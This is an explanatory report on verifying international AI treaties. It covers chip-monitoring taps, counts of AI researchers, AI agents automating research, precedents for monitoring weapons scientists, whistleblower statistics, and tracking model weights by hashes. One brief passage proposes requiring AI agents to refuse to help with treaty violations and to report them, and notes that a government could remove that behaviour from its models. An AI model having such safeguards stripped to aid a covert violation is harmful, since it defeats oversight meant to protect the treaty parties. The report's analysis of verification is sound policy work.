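| Memory wiping | Complete process on a Raspberry Pi, calculation speeds on H200 hardware | A full wipe of a rack of AI chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for a 13-billion-weight model | Proofs for frontier models with exact rounding |
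| Secure auditing room | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A room that can replay AI work without leaking secrets |

A specification by Cankaya and colleagues, published at Oxford in April 2026, describes a tap that would hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre and rewrite the parts of each message that could carry hidden information. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design does not cover replay or the physical security of the site.

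The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design covers more of the process but is less settled. Cankaya calls it a current best idea and asks readers to find mistakes. Open questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power them and how much secret computing would matter. The design is meant to be ready for use within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent.

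Amodo Design, the firm behind the memory-wiping tests, is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200s, according to its status report *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that tolerates small rounding differences instead of requiring an exact match. The report describes the pilot as work in progress and gives no detection rates.

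Amodo Design also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team has technical authority over the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Tests like these could replace the assumed detection rates in the sampling calculations with measured ones.

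## How is the supply of skilled AI researchers measured?

A rival that knew how many AI chips a state had would still want to know how many people there could use them to train a frontier model. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), a study by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, calls talent one of the most clearly quantifiable inputs to AI. Names on papers are easy to count, but estimates of the number of researchers in the United States range from about 5,000 to more than 200,000, depending on whom they include.

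### Who would count?

Training a frontier model takes several kinds of skill. Some researchers invent new methods and publish them, while the engineers who run large training jobs may never have written a paper. Specialists in chips and data centres build and maintain the hardware. Many more people have a relevant degree and could learn one of these jobs in time. The training engineers probably matter most for latent capability, because a state preparing to break an agreement could use published methods but would still need a team able to make a large run succeed.

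None of the main public counts identifies these engineers. The broadest is in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses data from the company Zeki on people who have produced visible work such as research papers, datasets or new models. By that definition, the United States had 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in 2025. About 42 per cent had a PhD, so counting only PhD holders would give about 93,000.

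Zeki's data leave out China. A report co-written by the UN Industrial Development Organization used publications to estimate that China had 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, according to a summary by zhangxinyue (2025) for the news site TMTPost. Because the definitions differ, the two totals can't show which country has more.

MacroPolo counts only people with a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It took a random sample of 186 papers from the 2022 conference, which had 867 authors. At that average, all 2,671 accepted papers would have had about 12,450 authors, counting some people more than once. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that American institutions had 42 per cent of the authors and Chinese institutions 28 per cent, or roughly 5,200 and 3,500 of the estimated total.

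Counting the people behind particular models gives even smaller numbers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied the researchers who wrote papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution found 356 authors across seven papers, 31 of whom had worked on all seven.

| Who counts | United States | China |
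|---|---|---|
| People with visible AI work (Zeki) | 220,520 in 2025 | Not covered |
| The same, with a PhD | About 93,000 in 2025 | Not covered |
| Researchers who publish on AI | No matching figure | 52,000 in 2024 |
| Authors at NeurIPS, scaled up from the sample | About 5,200 in 2022 | About 3,500 in 2022 |
| Authors of DeepSeek's seven papers | Not applicable | 356 |
| Authors of all seven | Not applicable | 31 |

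If a treaty limited the number of AI researchers, the choice of definition would therefore matter far more than any error in the counting.

### Conference authors

MacroPolo chose NeurIPS because the conference is selective, accepting only about a quarter of submitted papers. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the organization used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find where each author had studied and now worked. It recorded both the country where each author worked and the country where their employer was headquartered. Someone at Tencent's American office therefore counts toward the United States by the first measure and China by the second, just as a rented chip can count toward several countries.

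The margin of error is 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which is about right for a random sample of 186 papers. Treating the 867 authors as independent would have given a margin of only 3 points, which is too narrow because co-authors often work in the same place. MacroPolo avoided sampling error for the papers chosen for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 per cent, by looking up all 955 authors.

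The share of authors whose first degree was from China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent in 2022, a change too large for sampling error to explain. The Economist later applied a similar method to the 2025 conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the authors had begun their studies in China, and that the proportion of Chinese graduates who stayed in China had more than doubled since 2019.

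These studies are better for comparing countries than for estimating the total supply. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* for the later figure. That increase alone would have made a count of authors grow nearly fourfold, but the number of people able to train a frontier model may not have grown at the same rate.

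Conference counts can also misstate each country's share of AI researchers. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, while universities working alone produced one. Many companies keep their methods secret, so their best engineers may publish nothing. If Chinese companies publish more freely than American ones, a conference count will overstate China's share. A country could also lower its count without losing any researchers by telling them to stop publishing.

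Zeki's broader search should find some of the people who write code or release models instead of papers, but it also has gaps. Its data show 6,610 authors and inventors in Singapore, 6,280 in Japan and 5,960 in South Korea, although Japan has about twenty times Singapore's population and South Korea has more AI patents per person than any other country. Zeki may find people more easily where records of their work are in English. The data also include many specialists in healthcare, bioinformatics and computer vision, most of whom have probably never worked on a frontier model.

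### DeepSeek's authors and company headcounts

The DeepSeek study comes closer to what a rival would want to know, because it starts from a company that has trained strong models. Zegart and Johnston looked up the careers of the people named on the company's papers. Their April 2025 edition covered five papers with 223 authors. A year later, two more papers raised the total to 356, even though the new edition used a stricter rule for whom to include.

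That total counts everyone named since the first paper, including any who have left, and omits staff whom the company didn't name, so it still isn't a headcount. The update found affiliations for only 271 of the 356, so career information is missing for about a quarter of them. An author list also shows little about how much each person contributed. The 31 people on all seven papers may be the core of the team, but that group would exclude someone who joined late and solved the hardest problem in the newest model.

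The update found that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who had been at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese institutions and three had left for other countries. The findings are compatible because the studies selected different people, and neither figure measures how often Chinese researchers in general return home. The DeepSeek authors had all worked with a Chinese company, while everyone in the other sample had already chosen to study or work in the United States.

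Headcounts from the companies themselves would be more direct, but a laboratory's total staff includes lawyers, salespeople and accountants. The report that zhangxinyue summarised lists 992 AI researchers at Tencent and 633 at Alibaba, but those figures come from publications, so they have the same gap as the conference counts. For a headcount to be useful in assessing latent capability, the company would have to identify which staff had worked on large training runs, and a rival would need some way to check, perhaps through interviews.

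### Knowledge that people can't write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice, or by working beside someone who has it, and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If frontier training depends heavily on such skill, experienced people will be hard to replace, and counting them will help measure latent capability. The count will be much less useful if a competent newcomer can learn the work from papers and published code.

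The best-known application of the idea to weapons is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They interviewed current and retired designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers described relying on judgement built up over years, for instance when deciding how far to trust a computer simulation that simplified the physics of an explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, this judgement would be lost when they died. They suggest that the world could in this sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because a later generation would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the skill.

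They also cite later bomb programmes. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from their spies, yet did not test a copy until 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took more than five years to test one, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. But both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so we can't tell from the delays how much time they lost to missing know-how.

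Some evidence suggests that frontier training also requires knowledge that outsiders can't get from publications. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the size or training time of several leading models. However, an engineer could write down much of this secret knowledge, and a spy could steal the document. Secrecy makes experienced staff valuable to a competitor, but it doesn't show that their knowledge is tacit.

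DeepSeek is evidence that a team can acquire the skill without long training abroad. Of its 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 who worked on all seven papers. In the 2025 data, Johnston and Zegart found that 24 per cent of contributors had ties to the United States, and 63 per cent of those had spent only one year there. DeepSeek's staff may still have relied on tacit knowledge they built up together. The group who had worked on every paper numbered 31 in both editions, so the company seems to have kept its most experienced people, as one would expect if their skill were hard to replace.

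Researchers also take their tacit knowledge with them when they move. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China, would change a national headcount by only one. He did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars and released the Kimi models, which are among the strongest that anyone can download.

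AI researchers can also practise on a small scale, unlike the very few people who have designed nuclear weapons. Anyone with a few chips can train a small model and see within hours whether an idea works. Most of the proposed agreements would let people continue training below some limit, so general skill would survive. Experience with very large runs might fade under a strict treaty, because small runs give little practice in managing problems such as failing machines, which become much harder to handle with tens of thousands of chips.

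Tacit knowledge probably slows a new frontier team but doesn't stop one that has money, chips and good engineers. Nobody appears to have measured the delay. Listing experienced teams would make more sense than counting individuals, and the list would be shorter. Stanford HAI's chart of who made the notable models of 2025 names 20 organisations, and three of them (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) account for 42 models. A list like this would miss a new team hired from the old ones until it released a model.

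### When AI does part of the research

A headcount is useful only if a researcher does roughly the same amount of work from one year to the next, which is no longer a safe assumption at the leading companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used to copy short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors. They now use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and can write entire files.

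In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

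Anthropic says that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. The company compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings. Outsiders can't easily check the result. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Adding 30,000 agents to Anthropic's staff count would be a mistake, because one agent may finish a task in minutes while another gets stuck, and the company can start more whenever it has spare chips. The 26 per cent of work that Claude led can't be converted into a number of people either. If that work took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. But supervision takes time, and AI also speeds up much of the other 74 per cent, so the true figure could be lower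 or higher.

More direct estimates of the gain vary widely. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, but that the company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model had multiplied their output by four, which the company thought was a little high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that research was significantly faster with AI, but that it did not believe research was moving twice as fast. Globaia cites a November assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which put progress at Anthropic at about double. That figure is second-hand, and Globaia says METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than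 would be ideal.

Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount if people still have to decide what to try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also make those decisions. The agents worked on the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that had not yet been published, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model is suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra chips for experiments and internet access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

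Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including debugging their machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. They proposed sensible hypotheses, several close to the original authors' own, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It kept rejecting its own drafts in review, and responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

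Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. But the organisers also helped the agents by giving them an extra day and asking them to rewrite unreadable drafts. In a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the failures do not seem to be limited to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

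The engineering result may matter more for latent capability than the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that a computer can check. Agents already beat human experts at some tasks scored this way, such as speeding up the training of small models. A state that wanted to build a prohibited system quickly would mostly apply known methods, so agents could make up for some of the engineers it lacked if it had a capable model and enough chips to run it. A small workforce would then be weak evidence of a long breakout time.

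Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest measures that would detect this kind of substitution. One is the capital share of AI research spending, which is the share spent on things like computing rather than on people. If a laboratory spent $1 billion on salaries and $4 billion on computing, the capital share would be 80 per cent. If it then doubled its computing budget without hiring anyone, the share would rise to about 89 per cent while the headcount stayed the same. But higher chip prices or a single large training run would also raise the share, even if AI did no more of the research. Chan and colleagues would therefore combine it with other measures, including how researchers spend their time.

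## How could a treaty monitor researchers?

Even a complete list of a state's AI researchers would not show what they are working on. To find out, inspectors would have to follow people's careers, talk to them, or hope that some of them come forward. UN inspectors tried this with Iraq's weapons scientists. Western governments instead paid Soviet weapons scientists to do other work.

### Iraq's weapons scientists

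In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to name everyone who was working or had worked on its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programmes. Inspectors could interview anyone they chose without Iraqi officials present, and take people and their families abroad for the interviews.

Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspection commission, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had listed some 400 people. Inspectors in the 1990s had interviewed more than 3,500 people or learned of them from documents and other sources. Iraq then added about 80 names, but its list was still less than 14 per cent of the earlier total. Blix could see the gap only because his predecessors had spent years building their own list. For AI, the author lists of published papers could serve the same purpose, at least for people who published before the treaty.

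By late January the commission had asked 11 people for private interviews, and all of them insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate. By 7 March it had asked 38, and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix told the Council that the interviews were useful, but that it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq. He planned to request interviews abroad. The inspectors left on 18 March, just before the American-led invasion.

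After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a search team led by the United States, found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. The scientists' reluctance to talk was therefore poor evidence of hidden weapons. They may have feared their own government, which had reasons to obstruct the inspectors even without weapons to hide. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, Saddam Hussein worried that inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers that wanted to overthrow him. A state that keeps its AI researchers away from foreign inspectors might likewise be protecting military or commercial secrets unrelated to any violation.

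Inspectors learned a lot after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over a large collection of documents. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February, and relatives killed him within days.

### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

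The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research so they would not have to sell their skills to other governments. A sister centre followed in Ukraine. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The centre had an advantage over Iraq's compulsory list because scientists who wanted a grant had a reason to identify themselves and describe their work.

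Some evidence suggests that the money helped. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The grants may not explain the whole difference, since scientists who applied for Western money may already have been less willing to work for such countries.

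It was harder to ensure that the money reached the right people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 97 projects in a similar programme run by the Department of Energy. More than half of the roughly 6,450 people paid did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Grants for AI researchers would face the same difficulty in defining who qualifies, and would cost more per person. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year, less than some earn now, would cost $5 billion annually.

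The Moscow centre also depended on Russia's consent. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, did so in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

### Measures proposed for AI

Proposals for AI treaties combine several ways of learning about researchers' work. Most of these methods need more cooperation from the monitored state than counting chips from trade records does.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Cooperation it needs |
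|---|---|---|
| Declared staff lists | Who has relevant experience, and which known experts are missing | Names from employers, and records to check them against |
| Employment monitoring | Experienced people who leave known jobs without an explanation | Regular reports from employers or the government |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts, or with a declaration | Access to named people, preferably in private |
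| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee recognises and reports | Legal protection and a safe way to make contact |
| Resident inspectors | Work that differs from what the organisation declared | Permanent access to offices, staff and computer systems |

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would monitor the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics or work in neighbouring fields. One departure would mean little, because researchers retire, fall ill and start companies, but it would be worth asking about a dozen engineers who left the same training team within a few months with no known new employer. Governments may, however, regard what key personnel do in detail as a military secret. Even full cooperation has limits because, as *Verification for International AI Governance* points out, a state can give a credible account of what a known team does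 but would find it very hard to show that no other team exists.

Interviews can test such an account. Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to an agreed list, so that inspectors could compare answers without collecting trade secrets. They suggest that a national verification office could hire interviewers from third countries, who might seem less threatening to researchers. Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, possibly with the researcher's home state watching to prevent misconduct. The home state's presence could intimidate the researcher, which was the problem Blix had in Baghdad. A neutral observer could also prevent misconduct and would be less likely to intimidate the researcher.

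To support whistleblowing, Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see parts of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise and report false statements. Regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors would make it harder for a state to cut off contact. The whistleblowing programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people in OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a team that size independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a team of 20. Real decisions are not independent, because everyone on a secret project faces the same threats and many may believe in its purpose. This may be why assessments differ. *Mechanisms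 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues are less sure.

If AI agents take over most of the engineering, teams could also shrink, leaving fewer people who know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues expect some managers and data-centre workers to remain. They also raise the possibility of requiring the agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that behaviour from its models, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

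Resident inspectors would see more than visiting inspectors. Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese auditors in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from prohibited research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. But an auditor in an AI laboratory would learn valuable methods and could remember them after returning home. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors as an extreme precaution.

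### Governments already restrict AI staff

A treaty that monitored researchers would need access to people whom governments have begun to guard. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the newspaper, this was guidance rather than a ban, but those who went had to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees couldn't travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so they are evidence that the practice exists but don't establish how many people it affects.

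The United States controls what people may share more than where they may go. Under its "deemed export" rules, telling a foreign citizen about a controlled technology can require a licence, even inside the United States. Since 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

These controls show that both governments treat skilled people as a strategic asset. They also give each government records that a treaty could use, such as travel reports and licence applications. But a government that wants its researchers to avoid foreigners is unlikely to welcome private meetings between them and foreign inspectors.

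### Twenty people among 10,000

Monitoring a large workforce for a small secret project would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors watch 10,000 people, 20 of whom work on such a project. If a screening test based on interviews and employment records catches 90 per cent of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 18 people who work on the project and 499 who don't.

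| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the secret project | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not on it | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Only 3.5 per cent of the people flagged would be on the project. The US National Research Council made a similar calculation about polygraph tests in 2003. In its example, a test that caught eight of the ten spies among 10,000 employees also flagged about 1,600 innocent people.

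Inspectors could not tell from the total number of flags whether a project existed. Without a project, the same test would flag about 500 people, and chance alone could easily raise that to 517. Inspectors would therefore have to investigate individuals. If they took the 517 in random order, they would on average reach the first real member of the project at about the 27th case. An intelligence agency could investigate that many people, and one confirmed case might expose the whole project. But if there were no project, inspectors could investigate all 500 people and still not be sure that none existed.

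A second test of the same accuracy would reduce the list to about 16 project members and 25 others, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. Comparing the interviews with a different kind of evidence, such as records of how a data centre's chips were used, would therefore help more than repeating them. Someone who is nervous with foreign officials will probably be nervous again, so a repeat interview's errors would not be independent of the first's.

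### Retaliation, coercion and civil liberties

An investigation could lead to a lost job or a refused visa for the 499 people wrongly flagged, and to much worse in some countries. Inspectors could reduce the harm by keeping names confidential and checking records before approaching anyone. They should also treat a refusal to talk as a reason to look elsewhere for evidence, because the refusals in Iraq proved little.

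Whistleblowers take a greater risk. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against them, their families and close associates, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting. Other parties would offer asylum and arrange safe travel, and mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. A government could still threaten relatives who stay behind. Anonymity also offers little protection when only 20 people know a secret, because their employer can guess who told it. Someone might also invent a violation to collect a reward or harm a rival, so inspectors would need to confirm a report before anyone acted on it.

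Either side may coerce testimony. A government can make its scientists rehearse their answers, and an interviewer can pressure someone who fears for their career. More reliable lie detectors might help inspectors, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

A government could also use a register of researchers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends, but they argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison may persuade someone who shares their view of the danger, but it doesn't show that each measure is necessary. A treaty that relied mainly on monitoring chips could monitor fewer people.

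### Banning research

Scher and colleagues want to monitor people partly because their treaty would restrict certain kinds of research. These include research on training general-purpose systems to be much more capable or to need much less compute, on methods for training outside monitored facilities, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

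Without the ban, better algorithms would undermine the training limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP, an amount the treaty would not monitor, to match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute required by an estimated factor of 7.2.

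Scher and colleagues would check the ban through interviews, employment monitoring, resident auditors and inspections of the methods used in permitted training runs. An unfamiliar algorithm in a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be evidence of restricted research. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts with many researchers and chips, but concede that a search for a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The ban could therefore slow a field that depends on open publication and large teams, but no party could be confident that all the research had stopped.

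Restricting ideas has precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. American courts have not settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. The government sued a magazine, The Progressive, in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to attempt certain genetic experiments. But AI methods are already in textbooks and in commercial use, so a ban would have to separate forbidden research from permitted research in a field that millions of people work in or study.

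### Making research public instead

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would do almost the opposite. Axios' *First look* (2026) described greater transparency from AI laboratories as one of the plan's main ways of slowing the race. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, recommends "total research transparency". Almost all the code, experiments and training runs in Plan A's monitored research data centres would be public, though model weights and some training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time in these data centres and run their own experiments on the latest models.

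The supplement gives several reasons for this. Outside experts could find mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe, so governments would not have to depend on the company's own staff for advice. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors saw each discovery immediately. Someone planning a prohibited training run in one of these data centres would also have to deceive everyone who might analyse the logs, not just a small team of auditors.

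A post by a METR evaluator on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports the idea from experience. When METR assessed the risks at AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. The evaluator argues that full transparency would let outsiders discover problems they had not thought to ask about, and would make it almost trivial to check whether a company followed a rule.

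The main objection is that a secret project could read the research too. RAND warns that stolen or leaked algorithmic insights could save an adversary years of work. The supplement accepts this risk because it considers bad regulation a greater worry than covert projects, and it proposes to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. It also expects opposition from leading companies, which would lose valuable trade secrets, and from much of the US government, which would give up part of its lead over China. Companies might avoid safety research that could produce embarrassing results if they could no longer keep those results private.

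Secrecy might protect less than its supporters hope. The supplement compares three arrangements and gives a rough guess of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Who could see the research | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with edited reports for the public | About 47% |
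| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or communicate | About 14% |

The writers say they are not security experts, so their figures are only a starting point. They estimate that nearly half of the progress would leak under filtered transparency, mostly because researchers would go home with what they had learned. RAND also notes that insights can spread through conversations and visible screens, though it thinks better protection is possible. The strictest arrangement would keep most algorithms secret by confining researchers to the site, which would restrict their freedom far more than interviews or an employment register.

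Publishing research would give every state a better idea of what its rivals could build, but it would also increase the latent capability of any state with enough chips to use the results. It also would not reveal a separate team that published nothing. The METR evaluator doubts that governments and companies will accept full transparency, and expects a more limited system based on independent auditors. In METR's first attempt to test a company's safeguards from the inside, one employee spent three weeks on the work and could not discuss it even with a manager.

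## Can model weights be counted and kept track of?

An engineer can remember a model's design but not its weights, which is one reason *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, treats weights as easier to protect than the ideas behind them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte. Moving that much data over an ordinary office network takes a little over two hours and may leave traces. But a computer can copy the file exactly, and the copy works as well as the original.

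### Models, copies and descendants

The parties would first have to agree on what counts as one model. Suppose a company has trained one large model from scratch, then trained it further into four versions for its customers. The customers have fine-tuned those versions 2,000 times, training them a little more for their own purposes. The company serves everyone from 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A one-terabyte model needs the memory of at least eight H200s, so up to 12,500 copies could be running at once.

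| Unit | Total | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained from scratch | 1 | Another large training run |
| The company's own versions | 4 | Further training by the company |
| All versions, including customers' | 2,004 | Any customer with a few chips |
| Copies in chip memory | Up to 12,500 | More demand, from one hour to the next |

The first total is the most stable, and inspectors could check it against what they know about large training runs. But it would leave out a version with a dangerous skill that the original lacked. A count of every version would include it, along with thousands of harmless ones that the company may never have looked at.

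The number of copies of a model's weights is the least useful indicator of latent capability. A state with one copy can make more whenever it has chips to run them on, so a second copy adds almost nothing to its capability. A rival would learn more from a list of models and who holds each one. The number of copies matters mainly for security, because any of them could be stolen. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy can compromise an otherwise secure system.

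### Registers in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act provides the nearest thing to a register of models. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. These rules have applied since August 2025.

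The EU AI Act's unit of counting is the model, and the Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so almost all fine-tuned versions are not counted as new models. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses a rival would worry about most.

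The United States briefly asked for something closer to an inventory of weights. An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and how they protected those weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A week before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a rule that would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for firms based in allied countries. The rule did not cover open-weight models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying. Licences would have recorded exports of weights, but not the number of copies kept in the United States.

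The January 2026 rule on chip exports has since created a narrower duty. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must certify that their customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government. The government could then learn of some transfers, if the customers keep their promise.

### What a hash can prove

A treaty register could identify each model by its hash, the short fingerprint that inspectors would also use to check network traffic. If a file on a server produces the registered hash, it is almost certainly an exact copy of the declared model, and inspectors can confirm this without seeing the weights. To avoid reading a whole one-terabyte file, they could have the owner divide it into a million one-megabyte blocks and commit to a hash of each, then test blocks at random. Both sides would have to trust the computer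 that calculates the hashes, because the owner already knows which hashes it should produce.

A hash identifies an exact file, so changing one weight in a trillion produces an unrelated hash even though the model behaves as before. A match is therefore strong evidence that two files contain the same model, but a mismatch could mean a different model, a new version or the same model saved in another format. To tell these apart, inspectors would have to compare the weights themselves or test how the models behave.

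A hash can't show that a copy is the only one, because it is calculated from that file alone and comes out the same however many other copies exist. Verifying deletion has the same problem. Inspectors could confirm that a particular disk no longer contains the weights, for instance by having the owner overwrite it with numbers the inspectors choose, but they would learn nothing about disks they haven't seen.

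Arms control has usually dealt with objects that can only be in one place. When the United States eliminated B-52 bombers under the START treaty, it cut them up and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. By contrast, a government that announced it had deleted a model could offer access logs and let inspectors interview its staff, but even the government might not be certain that every backup was gone.

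### Security levels

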